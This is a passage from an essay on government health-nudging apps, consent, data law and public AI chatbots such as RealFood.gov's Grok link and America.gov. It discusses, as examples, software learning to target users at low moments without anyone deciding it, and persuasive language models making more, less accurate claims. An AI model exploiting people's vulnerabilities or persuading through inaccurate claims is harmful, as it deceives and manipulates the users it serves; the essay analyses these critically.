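| Writes its own messages | No; staff write the templates |
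| Learns which messages make people walk | No; it predicts opens and ratings |

Yeung calls the power of hypernudges "extraordinarily strong". NudgeRank's gain of 82 steps a day doesn't support that description, though she was writing mainly about companies such as Google and Facebook, which have far more data and attention to work with. Whether a nudge is manipulative is a separate question from how strong it is, because a dishonest message is still dishonest when its effect is tiny, and a million people may receive it.

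The reinforcement learning that Chiam and colleagues propose could make NudgeRank a fuller hypernudge. HeartSteps, a research app, already uses this method to choose when to send messages. Such software might start targeting some people after a bad night, because they are easiest to influence then. Nobody at the Board would have decided to exploit low moods, and perhaps nobody would know it was happening.

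This exposes a gap in Susser and colleagues' account, which requires the influencer to hide the influence on purpose. Farah is in the same position whether an official chose the tactic or the software came to use it without anyone planning it. A better rule would hold operators responsible for patterns they could have found by checking. The Board could check its system's message times against people's sleep data, and stop the system from using any pattern the Board would be embarrassed to explain.

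### "A human expert"

Chiam and colleagues think a nudge has to seem to come from a human expert, even though software decides who gets it. They may only mean that messages should sound knowledgeable and humane, which would be honest enough.

Personal details in a message can mislead even when every word is true. If general advice such as "try a brisk walk after dinner" includes Farah's own step count, she may reasonably assume that someone has looked at her case, and so misunderstand who is advising her and why.

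Hausman and Welch admit that honest persuasion may succeed because of a soft smile or an "aura of authority" rather than a sound argument, but they see a huge difference in aim between someone who offers reasons and someone who sets out to exploit a weakness. A doctor can't help having authority, but a system designed to use a doctor's authority to support a choice no doctor made is closer to exploitation.

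The Board could test whether the impression matters by adding a line to the app such as "Our health team wrote this tip and software chose it for you." If people respond as before, the Board loses nothing by being candid. If the response falls, part of the effect came from a mistaken belief, and the Board shouldn't count that part as a success. A conversational coach would need a blunter statement, because no expert has written or read what it is about to say.

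### Public policy, unnoticed nudge

A government can announce that it nudges people without anyone noticing a particular nudge. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, distinguishes "type interference transparency", which is openness about the kind of method in use, from "token interference transparency", which is openness about each use of it. He imagines a government that openly adopts subliminal images to fight obesity and splices pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, where no viewer could notice them.

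Bovens argues that a watchful person should, in principle, be able to spot each nudge and work out its purpose. He doesn't require a notice with every nudge, partly because he thinks such techniques "work best in the dark". Being able to spot nudges protects people who voted against being nudged, and it lets citizens raise the alarm if the government oversteps its mandate. A canteen's placement of fruit meets this standard because anyone can see where the fruit is. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* similarly argues that a nudge isn't necessarily acceptable just because the government would be willing to defend it in public.

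Farah's app only partly passes Bovens's test. She can see the message and guess that it is meant to get her walking, but however watchful she is, she can't see why the software chose it for her. Bovens was writing about nudges that look the same to everybody. For a personalised nudge, his test requires the app to tell her why she got this message, at least when she asks.

Experiments suggest that explaining a nudge weakens it only a little, even if nudges work best when people don't notice them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, which records the treatment someone would want if they were too ill to say. The form had options already selected. The researchers told some people about these defaults beforehand and others afterwards, with a chance to change their answers. The defaults still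 influenced people's choices in both groups.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues had 498 participants decide how much real money to give towards cutting carbon emissions. A suggested amount, filled in by default, raised contributions. The researchers told some participants that the default might influence them, others what it was for, and others both. None of these disclosures significantly changed the default's effect. A large drop in the effect would probably have shown up, though disclosure may still make some difference.

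Later work is, if anything, more encouraging. Yavor Paunov and colleagues reported in 2019 that explaining how a default works can make it more effective. UCLA Anderson Review's *Are You Nudging Me?* summarises the research similarly, saying that people aren't necessarily put off by knowing that someone is steering them.

These experiments tested defaults in one-off decisions. People may treat a default as a recommendation, and disclosing it doesn't make the recommendation worse. A message that said "we sent this because you seem low" might work very differently. Some people would delete the app, which would show that they had never accepted the method. Singapore could test how its own users respond to disclosure by adding explanations to a random share of its messages and comparing how much the two groups walk.

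The findings weaken the practical case for secrecy. A ministry that hides its methods can't simply assume that openness would ruin them.

### What makes a talking machine persuasive

A conversational coach can argue with Farah when she says she is too tired, for instance by citing research on exercise and fatigue. Researchers have mostly tested this kind of persuasion on political and social questions rather than health habits.

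In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received basic details about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4 per cent of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did about as well as a person. This suggests that GPT-4's advantage came from the personal data.

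A much larger study, however, found that personalisation had little effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, using 707 political issues. Personalising the arguments added less than one percentage point to their persuasive effect on average. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions about how to argue by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

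The larger study is better evidence of how much personalisation adds, though a few facts about someone's politics are a poor substitute for years of health records. If its result holds for health, giving a ministry's coach Farah's file would make the coach little more persuasive, but it might still need the file to keep its advice safe.

The result also makes it harder to separate persuasion from manipulation. Hausman and Welch want governments to give people information. But Farah can't check 20 claims about sleep and heart disease in a ten-minute chat, and if the coach persuades her by making more claims than she can assess, she is deferring to it rather than reasoning with it. If some of the claims are false, it is also deceiving her. A health coach should therefore make fewer claims and give sources for them, even if that makes it less convincing.

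None of this shows that an AI coach can talk people into exercising. An opinion about tax policy can change in ten minutes, but a walking habit takes months to form. The AI coach in the Stanford trial improved people's attitudes to exercise without making them more active than the comparison group. The immediate danger is that a coach will persuade people of inaccurate claims about their health.

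### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act is the most direct attempt to turn these distinctions into law, though of the governments whose tools have been described so far, it binds only Greece's. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

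Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where they distort behaviour and significant harm is likely. Both prohibitions have applied since February 2025. They cover systems with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour, so a provider can breach them without intending the result. This partly closes the gap that Susser and colleagues leave.

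Most of Farah's messages would be lawful because they are harmless. The streak prompt may exploit loss aversion, but it would probably just lead to a walk. Even the low-mood message would probably be lawful. It is arguably manipulative, but a short walk isn't a significant harm, and a passing low mood isn't one of the vulnerabilities that Article 5(1)(b) lists. Someone with long-term depression would have a stronger claim to protection, because the condition can amount to a disability.

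A public health coach could still breach the Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a wellbeing chatbot meant to support a healthy lifestyle that exploits users' weaknesses and leads them into dangerous behaviour, such as exercising excessively without rest or water. The prohibition can apply even if the provider meant well, as long as it is reasonable to expect some users to follow the advice and suffer serious harm. A coach that learned to keep people with eating disorders exercising, because they respond reliably to targets, would be a plausible case.

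Article 50 also requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. This duty took effect in August 2026. Amendments to the Act that year postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but kept this duty and the two prohibitions. A Greek or other European AI coach that posed as a human dietitian would therefore break the law even if its advice were excellent.

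The duty is narrower than Bovens's test. Farah would learn that she was talking to software, but not why it raised the subject of walking that evening. It is also unclear whether the duty covers a one-way notification that staff wrote and software selected. The law prevents the worst cases, but a government that wants to treat people honestly will have to do more than the law requires.

### Teaching instead of steering

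The main alternative to nudging is to improve people's own decision-making, which Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff call boosting in *Nudging and Boosting* (2017). A nudge changes the setting in which someone chooses, while a boost teaches a skill they can use in any setting. Boosting has to be done openly, because people can't learn a skill without knowing they are being taught. They can also decline a boost by not taking part.

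A boost could, for example, help Farah understand risk. She might read that exercise cuts the risk of some disease by 31 per cent, which sounds dramatic. The boost would teach her to ask, "31 per cent of what?" If 10 in every 1,000 people like her would otherwise get the disease, exercise would lower that to about 7. She can then decide whether three fewer cases per thousand is worth an hour of her day. She can also ask what the percentage refers to when she reads another headline or message from the ministry.

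A boost for exercise might teach her to link a plan to a cue, such as "if it's my day off and I've had lunch, I'll walk to the park." An AI coach could help her write the first few plans and then let her continue on her own. Koralus's proposal that AI should ask people questions instead of framing their choices is similar, although he is more interested in helping them think for themselves than in teaching particular skills.

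Boosting also addresses a worry that short trials can't settle. Bovens warns that a nudge may succeed at first but fail in the long run, because people who get used to being steered may take less responsibility for their own welfare. He calls this infantilisation and accepts that it is hard to measure. He also allows that the opposite may happen, since someone nudged towards healthy food may come to like it. A useful test would be to stop the messages for three months and see who keeps walking.

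The drawback of boosts is that they take more effort. Farah can glance at a reminder in two seconds, but learning to read risk figures or plan around her shifts is hard after a 12-hour night. People with the most spare time and education may therefore benefit most. A reminder is also the better tool when the problem isn't a lack of skill, such as when someone knows how to plan a walk but forgets to take it.

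A boost is not automatically neutral either, because whoever designs the lesson decides which skills matter. A course on planning exercise, for example, assumes that people should exercise. But people can use what they learn for other purposes, including deciding that they would rather spend the time sleeping. An agency that judges its coaching app by how often people use it would be slow to offer such lessons, because people who have learned to plan their own walks have less reason to open the app.

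## Have the people being nudged agreed to it?

If Farah ticked a box asking for messages on days when she seems low, she would be agreeing to one kind of nudge. Healthy 365 users instead accept a single set of terms when they open an account, and the Health Promotion Board treats that as agreement to the messages, the data collection behind them and much else.

Consent justifies something only if people had a fair idea of what they were agreeing to and could have said no without losing anything they were owed. It also doesn't last indefinitely. Someone who agreed to use a step counter in 2020 hasn't agreed to whatever it is later used for.

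### What a Healthy 365 user accepts

The Board last revised its terms of use, *The Healthy 365 App* (2026), on 20 February 2026. The clause on data is three sentences long and mostly refers users to a separate document, the Health Promotion Board's *Healthy 365 App Privacy Statement*. That document covers names, addresses, weight, steps, sleep and meal logs, as well as heart rate for people who link a device that measures it. The main permissions would affect Farah like this:

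| What the user accepts | What it could mean for Farah |
|---|---|
| "Personalised messages, recommendations, notifications or nudges" | The reminder at one in the afternoon |
| Use of data to train and test AI | Her sleep records help a model choose messages for other people |
| Linking with other public programmes and health providers | The Board sets her step count beside her screening results |
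| Sharing with other public agencies to deliver services to her | A different ministry receives some of her records |
| Disclosure if the law requires it | Police with a lawful order obtain her records |
| Continued use of old data after she closes her account | Her past sleep records stay in use |

The statement is fairly candid. It mentions both nudges and AI by name, and the Board promises to remove identifying details from AI training data "as far as practicable". But Farah has to accept most of these permissions together. She can turn off location services and decide whether to link her watch, but the statement gives her no way to accept the reminders and refuse the AI training.

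The Board may also amend the terms at any time. Amendments take effect as soon as it posts them, and anyone who keeps using the app is treated as having agreed. The current privacy statement covers data from linked devices and check-ins at exercise venues, which the previous one, *The Healthy 365 App* (2024), didn't mention. Some changes favour users. The Board now promises to delete or anonymise data when its retention period ends, and says it doesn't store the coordinates of people who check in. But under the terms, a user who joined in 2024 and kept using the app has agreed to all these changes, probably without noticing them.

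People don't want to read a new consent form for every minor change in wording. A sensible rule would be to ask again when a change would surprise the people it affects. Collecting heart rates for the first time seems to be such a change. The Board does ask before it connects another app, so it can seek permission for one thing at a time.

### An experiment or an improvement?

Singapore's 2023 trial relied on consent that participants had already given. According to Chiam and colleagues, this consent covered collecting data, sending messages and evaluating the results. The paper doesn't mention telling anyone that recipients of the messages would be chosen at random, or that employees of the company selling the software would analyse the results.

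No ethics committee reviewed the trial either, because the researchers classed it as quality improvement. The idea behind that label is reasonable. A clinic that tries two versions of a reminder letter to see which prevents more missed appointments is running its service well, and treating this like a drug trial would waste everyone's time. Research, by contrast, aims at knowledge that others can use elsewhere, and it usually needs independent review.

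Singapore's trial fits both descriptions. The programme already existed, the messages were mild, and everyone kept their rewards. The Board could also have sent the messages to every user without studying them, and it would be odd to require ethical approval for testing a message but not for sending it untested to a million people. But the trial also looks like research, because Chiam and colleagues set out formal hypotheses, chose a matched comparison group and published a paper about the potential of such systems to "improve global health outcomes".

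An independent committee would probably have approved the trial, perhaps without requiring fresh consent. It might also have asked whether people with a history of eating disorders should get prompts to exercise harder, or how a participant could complain. Because the Board was approving a study of its own programme, somebody else needed to ask those questions, and asking them would have taken little effort.

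### A form in Wolverhampton

The English trial asked people for their consent, and 34,900 adults gave it, or 17 per cent of Wolverhampton's adult population, according to the Department of Health and Social Care. The consent form, held by the trial registry ISRCTN, explained that the study would test whether rewards make people healthier and that each participant would be randomly assigned to one of four groups. It named the company running the app, the evaluators and the department funding the whole study. People could leave at any time without giving a reason.

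The form also stated that the app company and the evaluators would destroy their data six months after the pilot ended, and that the department would destroy its copy after eight years. The researchers acknowledged that someone might in principle recognise a participant from records without a name, for example if few others resembled them. The app then showed a separate privacy notice and asked people to agree to that too.

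The form described the rewards as low, medium and high without giving amounts, so people accepted the draw without knowing that one group could earn £183 for meeting its goals and another nothing. If someone withdrew, the researchers could also keep analysing their data under a code. The form was long, too, and it protected only the people who read it. Still, participants in Wolverhampton could have known that they were in an experiment, while those in Singapore probably couldn't.

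### What it costs to say no

Farah can refuse to install a health app, but she gives up the vouchers that come with it. This isn't coercion in any ordinary sense, because turning down a $5 voucher, unlike refusing a mugger, leaves her no worse off than she was before the offer.

The comparison depends on what people would have had otherwise, and a government can change that. Suppose Farah pays $600 a year for compulsory national health insurance, and the ministry takes $56 off for people who share their step counts and meet their goals. If she refuses, she still pays $600. Now suppose the ministry first raises everyone's premium to $656 to fund the discount. Participants pay $600, as they did before, but Farah pays $56 more for refusing. The ministry could advertise both schemes as discounts, but the second one fines her.

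Even a genuine offer is harder to refuse for people who are short of money. The City of Wolverhampton Council told residents that everyone could earn at least £40 by taking part. A tenant behind on the rent may accept while disliking everything else about the scheme. Their consent is still valid, but the department can learn very little from it about what they think of the scheme.

About 57 per cent of the people who received messages in Singapore's trial used a tracker supplied by the Board. Under the current terms, anyone who takes a free tracker must also sync it to the app, use it with the Board's programmes and accept the collection of its data. Someone who bought their own watch can stop syncing without breaking those terms. The *Privacy Policy* for LumiHealth, the Board's former programme with Apple, describes an app that people used with an Apple Watch and an iPhone, so anyone without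 both devices could not choose whether to take part.

Refusing is hardest when the request comes through a doctor. HealthTrack SG, which the Board offers with Google and other partners, is for patients with chronic conditions and their doctors, according to the programme's *Privacy Policy*. A patient may worry that saying no will make them seem difficult, even if the doctor wouldn't mind. The Wolverhampton form dealt with this by promising that refusal would not affect anyone's care or their access to any government service. The Board may share Healthy 365 users' data with family doctors, but the Healthy 365 terms contain no such promise, which could be added in a single sentence.

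The patient body Healthwatch England reports in Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* that some GPs and hospitals always tell patients when AI will take notes of a consultation, so that they can opt out, while others won't ask each time. An AI coach that patients reach through their GP would need a clearer rule on consent.

Leaving is harder than joining. Healthy 365 automatically enrols new users in some programmes, and they have to write to the Board to leave one, though they can close their whole account in the app. Participants in Wolverhampton also had to send an email to leave. By Thaler and Sunstein's standard that a nudge should be "easy and cheap to avoid", people who are enrolled automatically should be able to leave with one tap.

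### Why European law distrusts a citizen's yes

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a version of which Britain kept after Brexit, puts health data in a special category. Article 9 bans processing this data unless an exception applies. A step count alone may not qualify as health data, but weight, sleep and heart rate almost certainly do when an app uses them to assess someone's health.

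Explicit consent is one of the exceptions. People must give it freely, for a specific purpose, knowing what it involves, and by a clear act. They must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. A European ministry would struggle to meet these conditions with wording like Singapore's. Continuing to use an app isn't a clear act of agreement, and a single acceptance covering nudges, marketing and AI training isn't specific. Singapore's government doesn't have to meet these conditions, and the country's general data protection law exempts public agencies, which follow separate rules.

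The GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power, and gives public authorities as an example. If a shop asks Farah too many questions, she can go to another one, but she has only one health ministry. She may agree just to avoid trouble, even if no official would have caused any.

Public bodies can still sometimes rely on consent. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, accepted in 2020 that a town council could do so to email residents about roadworks, because people who decline lose no service and can find the same information elsewhere. A purely optional walking app could also meet that test, though this would be harder if using the app brought cheaper insurance.

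The law that sets the highest standard for consent also lets health ministries process Farah's data without her consent if they use a different exception, such as preventive medicine or public health. These exceptions need a basis in European or national law.

She gets other protections instead. A legislature has to provide the legal basis, and the ministry has to state its purpose, collect no more data than it needs, and assess the risks before processing health data on a large scale. If the ministry justifies the processing by its public tasks, she can object, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. These safeguards may well protect her better than consent she gave without reading the terms.

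Data protection law covers how a ministry uses a citizen's data, but her complaint may be about being steered. A ministry could handle every record lawfully and still have no answer when she says she never asked anyone to tell her to walk. Asking for her consent is easy, so a ministry should do it even where the law doesn't require it.

### When the terms change afterwards

Function creep is the later use of data or a system for purposes other than the one people agreed to. A well-known case is Singapore's TraceTogether, an app the government launched in March 2020 that recorded which phones had been close to one another. Ministers assured the public that the data would be used only to trace people exposed to Covid-19. By the start of 2021 nearly 80 per cent of residents had the app or a token that did the same job.

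In January 2021 Desmond Tan, the minister of state for home affairs, told parliament that police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations, because the Criminal Procedure Code already let them demand it. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had given the assurance, said he hadn't been thinking of the Code at the time. By then, police had sought the data in a murder case.

Parliament passed a law the next month that limited police use to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made other misuse an offence. This was an improvement, because legislators debated the exception in public and limited it, but it didn't restore the original promise. Many people would gladly let detectives use the data to catch a murderer, but nobody had asked them about that when they installed the app. Refusing also soon became harder, because the government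 then required the app or token for entry to many public places.

Healthy 365's privacy statement is more honest on this point, since it warns that the Board may disclose data if the law requires it. But the 2021 law covers contact-tracing data, not fitness records. Farah may have read the warning without imagining that her watch could show whether she was awake at three in the morning on a night when somebody broke into a neighbour's flat.

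Carrot Insights, a private company, held the data collected by Canada's Carrot Rewards app. It built the app with support from the Public Health Agency of Canada, and British Columbia's health ministry was its first provincial partner. *Evaluating the Carrot Rewards App* reports that users gave their age, gender, postal code and loyalty card number to register, and could earn points towards groceries, travel, films or petrol. The walking programme also needed access to their step data. The app closed in June 2019 for lack of funding, according to *Commercial app use linked with sustained physical activity in two Canadian provinces*.

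Optimity, a Toronto wellness company, later bought Carrot's assets and revived the name. It is unclear whether the purchase included users' records. Canada's federal privacy law could have allowed their transfer without fresh consent. It lets the seller of a business pass personal information to the buyer if the buyer keeps to the original purposes and tells people afterwards. The exemption doesn't apply when the main point of the deal is to sell the data.

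A user who joined in 2016 could reasonably have thought they were dealing with a government health programme. Three years later, control of their records could have depended on who bought what was left of the failed company. A ministry can prevent this by setting a deletion date in the contract, as the Wolverhampton form did for its app company, and by requiring the supplier to delete or return all the records if it closes.

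### What people tell pollsters

Even a perfect consent form records the consent of only the people who sign it. Other people pay for the app through their taxes and have a say in whether their government should nudge citizens this way. Surveys are the usual evidence of what they think.

Cass Sunstein and the consumer researcher Lucia Reisch have run many surveys about nudging. In *A World-Wide Consensus on Nudging?* (2017), they and Julius Rauber asked about 1,000 people in each of eight countries whether they approved of 15 hypothetical policies, without using the word "nudge". One was that the government "requires calorie labels at chain restaurants". Strong majorities approved of most of the policies in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Russia and South Africa. Approval was overwhelming in China and South Korea and much lower in Japan.

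None of the 15 policies involved personal data. They were measures such as labels, education campaigns, supermarket layouts and green energy defaults, which treat everyone alike. Someone who supports calorie labels hasn't thereby agreed to let a ministry study their sleep. The survey recorded only approval or disapproval, so weak approval counted as much as strong approval. Sunstein and colleagues also expected high approval in China partly because people might fear punishment for disapproving, even in an anonymous survey.

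One survey item, included as a test, proposed subliminal advertisements in cinemas against smoking and overeating. The researchers regarded this as manipulation and expected people to reject it, but rejection was not universal. Bovens had used almost the same example to show what a government must not do. A favourable poll wouldn't justify the advertisements, because they would still bypass the reasoning of everyone in the cinema, including those who had told the pollster they disapproved.

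Approval also depends on who is nudging. *Trusting nudges*, a later survey of five countries by Reisch and colleagues, found that people who trusted public institutions were more likely to approve of nudges. A scandal in an unrelated ministry could therefore lower support for a health app even if the app had not changed.

Recent polls on AI rarely cover lifestyle advice. The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) comes close with a question about the NHS App. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* covers dietary advice, while the Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* is about care from doctors. Horton's *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (2025) reports an Opinium poll for Nesta on government use of AI in general.

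| Survey | People asked | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Foundation | People in England, from a UK sample of 8,000, July to October 2025 | Would you be happy to get AI-generated advice for non-urgent care in the NHS App? | 49% yes, 32% no |
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, May 2026 | For which tasks would you trust only a human? | 32% dietary advice; 63% adjusting medicines |
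| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, June 2026 | How important is it that a provider tells you it is using AI in your care? | 72% extremely or very important |
| Horton | Over 2,000 UK adults, 2025 | Do you trust the public sector to use AI responsibly? | 40% yes |

People seem more comfortable with AI advice on food than on medicines, which is a good sign for AI lifestyle coaching. But the NHS question was about advice that people look for themselves, and they might answer differently about an app that gives advice unprompted. Support was weakest in the poorest social group, which prevention programmes are particularly meant to reach. In that group, 35 per cent were happy with the idea and 36 per cent weren't.

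Wording can greatly affect poll results. In the poll that Horton reports, 41 per cent agreed that AI is dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. That statement combines two claims, so a person who thinks AI is risky but usable with safeguards has no good answer. A survey by DSIT, the British government's science department, found 72 per cent of adults comfortable with government using data "to uncover patterns and trends". Either "AI" or "using data to uncover patterns" would fairly describe NudgeRank, so a minister could commission a reassuring poll or a worrying one about the same software.

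*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) helps explain such answers. In this experiment, people in Britain read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions, some made with AI and some by humans alone. When the description stressed that AI made the service more efficient, people trusted the government more but felt they had less control. When it stressed that AI decisions were hard to understand, reverse or challenge, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply.

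A step reminder matters far less than a bail decision, so the effect may be smaller for health apps. But the finding suggests that if a ministry tries to win people over with good results, trust may rise while people feel they have less and less say. In the Pew survey, 63 per cent wanted more say over whether their health providers use AI, and 21 per cent were comfortable with the say they had.

### Approving, joining and being owed a reason

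Wolverhampton's sign-up figures don't show that the public endorsed the scheme, although governments like to quote such figures as a sign of support. In a town of 1,000 adults with the same participation rates, about 170 would consent to join, 64 would enter the trial, and 37 would still be opening the app at least once a month by the end. The department beat its targets, but more than 800 of the 1,000 adults would never have joined.

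Suppose a pollster finds that 600 of the 1,000 approve. Many of those 600 would never use the app themselves but think it would be good for other people. Some of the 170 who joined might have signed up for the free tracker but disapprove of the scheme as a waste of money. Approval and participation can therefore rise or fall separately, so a government can't infer one from the other.

Neither figure shows that the scheme is justified to the people it affects. If the app targets Farah when she is low, she can object that it takes advantage of her, and the approval of 600 neighbours doesn't meet that objection. Her neighbours have no standing to agree on her behalf to something she could easily decide for herself.

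Majorities matter more for decisions a town has to make together, such as whether to spend public money on an app or a swimming pool. Even then, a poll is a poor way to decide, because respondents seldom hear what else the money could buy. Wolverhampton's elected council put the city forward for the pilot, which gave the scheme some democratic backing. Officials also held a panel with residents, but used it to plan the rewards. Grocery gift cards proved the most popular.

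## Who decides what the government's AI says about health?

People who take health advice from a government app are trusting whoever controls the advice, and who controls it can change after they sign up. This problem arose with two American government websites in 2026. RealFood.gov, a nutrition site, sent people's questions to a private company's chatbot. America.gov was meant to answer only from official sources, which the people in office can rewrite. Neither site coaches anyone or sends unrequested messages, but a ministry building a coach must also choose whose model will write the advice and whose facts it will use.

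### RealFood.gov and Grok

In January 2026 the Trump administration published new dietary guidelines. By early February their website, RealFood.gov, was urging visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food". Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* found that the site's question box only forwarded people to Grok's own website.

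In *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, Mullin (2026) compared Grok's advice with the guidelines, which recommend 1.2 to 1.6 grams of protein a day per kilogram of body weight. Given Mullin's age, height and weight, Grok recommended 0.8 grams per kilogram. When Mullin mentioned strength training four days a week, Grok's answer moved closer to the official range. Grok also advised limiting red meat, days after Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a cattle trade show that "beef is back on the menu".

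Grok contradicted the guidelines but wasn't obviously wrong. The lower figure is the long-standing recommended allowance, which is enough to prevent deficiency in people who don't exercise much. The nutritionists Mullin consulted thought the new range was better suited to people who exercise regularly. Grok's two answers arguably fitted Mullin better than one range for everybody.

Other answers were plainly unsuitable. 404 Media got Grok to recommend foods for inserting into the rectum and to discuss which part of the human body is the most nutritious to eat. A health department that had tried similar questions before launch would have learned how little there was to stop Grok from giving the public bad answers, though few visitors will ask such things and the reporters were trying to provoke bad answers.

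The government already had reasons to test Grok first. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* describes a February 2025 audit of five chatbots, including Grok. Researchers asked them about nutrition and four other subjects, and judged half the answers inaccurate or incomplete. Chatbots have improved a lot since then, but only a new test could show whether Grok was ready a year later. Alyssa Moran, a nutrition researcher quoted in STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool*, thinks AI could make tailored advice cheap and convenient. But she warns that it tends to repeat stereotypes about weight, and says governments shouldn't promote such tools until researchers have tested them much more.

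On 9 February reporters asked the administration why Grok was on the site. According to Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok*, the site then replaced the word "Grok" with "AI" but kept the link to grok.com. This made things worse, because visitors could no longer see whose chatbot they were about to use. A White House official said people could use any AI model they liked and that Grok was an approved government tool. Neither the White House nor the two departments responsible for the guidelines would say why they had chosen Grok, whether a contract covered the link, or what safeguards applied.

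### Depending on a supplier

The White House official described the chatbot as the ordinary public version of Grok, which means xAI, not the health department, chose its instructions. xAI can change those instructions quickly. In the summer of 2025, after Grok had produced racist and antisemitic posts, xAI removed an instruction telling it to be "politically incorrect". The company was right to do so, but a government that relies on the public version will also get any bad changes xAI makes.

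In February this lack of control may have helped some visitors, since Grok gave them mainstream advice on red meat that the official site played down. That was luck, because a supplier with a different view of meat, or a commercial interest in selling it, could have pushed the advice the other way, and the department could not have corrected it.

xAI also stood to gain from the link. Grok answered a few questions and then told visitors to sign up, with paid plans running to $300 a month. It used their conversations to train its models unless they turned this off, which required an account. Donald Moynihan, a professor of public policy, told Government Executive that the arrangement used public trust in government to find customers for Musk. A ministry could avoid most of this by paying for a private version, with its own instructions and a ban on training. That would still leave it dependent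 on the supplier for the model itself.

A government can also influence its AI supplier. In 2025 Trump signed an order banning "woke" AI models from the government, so a company that wants federal business has a reason to avoid answers that the White House dislikes. Using an outside model therefore doesn't guarantee independent advice. The public can't easily tell whether a change in the model's answers came from the supplier's judgement, government pressure or a routine software update.

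### America.gov's first two days

The White House launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single website for federal services. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the site uses Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok to answer questions with information from about 29,000 government websites. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's property and purchasing, runs the site.

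The National Design Studio built both America.gov and RealFood.gov. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), Trump set up the studio to make federal services easier to use and better looking. Those aims are worthwhile, but they don't require medical knowledge.

The America.gov chatbot's answers at first contradicted President Trump, who had just unveiled it. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists its answers on election fraud, climate change and whether Trump may serve a third term. The answers then started to vary, according to Lotz (2026), in *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6*, and The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

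| When | What people got | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September, at launch | Official sources show no fraud that changed the 2020 result | ABC News |
| 29 September, while Trump was still speaking | Refusals on the election, impeachment and his felony convictions | ABC News |
| 30 September, morning | A refusal for Lotz; for a colleague in Arkansas, the answer that Biden won | Lotz |
| 30 September | A refusal on election fraud, but a rebuttal of Trump's claim about record inflation | The Straits Times |
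| 30 September, late afternoon | Answers again for Lotz, including that Biden won | Lotz |

Nobody outside the government knows whether anyone changed the chatbot's answers, or who did. Legum (2026), in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, calls its refusals censorship. That is plausible because the refusals began within hours of the first embarrassing answers, and an operator needs only minutes to add an instruction to avoid politics.

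There are also innocent explanations. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that when a question is close to what a model treats as political, the model may answer it one time and refuse it the next by chance. Gemini and Grok may also differ in which questions they treat as political. And because America.gov stores some answers for up to two hours, one chance refusal could reach many people. These explanations fit Wednesday's inconsistent results well, but they fit less well with the switch from answers to refusals on several questions during Trump's speech.

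The GSA didn't immediately respond when Lotz asked about the chatbot's safeguards, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. Publishing the chatbot's instructions, with the date of each change, would do much to settle the matter, because without that record even an administration that had done nothing wrong would struggle to prove it.

An instruction to avoid politics can be harmless, and a passport clerk would also decline to discuss impeachment. But politicians can make almost any subject political, including health. If the chatbot may refuse political questions while the president is arguing with doctors about vaccines, somebody has to decide whether a parent's question about vaccines is medical or political.

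The site was still answering health questions that week. Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 of them, on autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported that it got some things right and others wrong. Gounder (2026) also points out in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that its health answers cite agencies run by Kennedy. On launch day, Kennedy told a conference that AI could free people from "medical tyranny" by giving them a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Because the chatbot draws on Kennedy's department, it is a poor source of a second opinion on his policies.

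More people will soon have a reason to use the site. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that the launch-day order requires agencies to connect many of their services to it, and people should be able to enrol in Medicare there in 2027. People who visit the site to fill in a form may well also ask it health questions, such as whether to get a vaccine.

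### When officials rewrite the source

Limiting a chatbot to official sources protects people only if the sources are sound. On 19 November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, changed its web page on autism and vaccines. The old page stated that researchers had found no links between vaccine ingredients and autism. The new text reads, "'Vaccines do not cause autism' is not an evidence-based claim."

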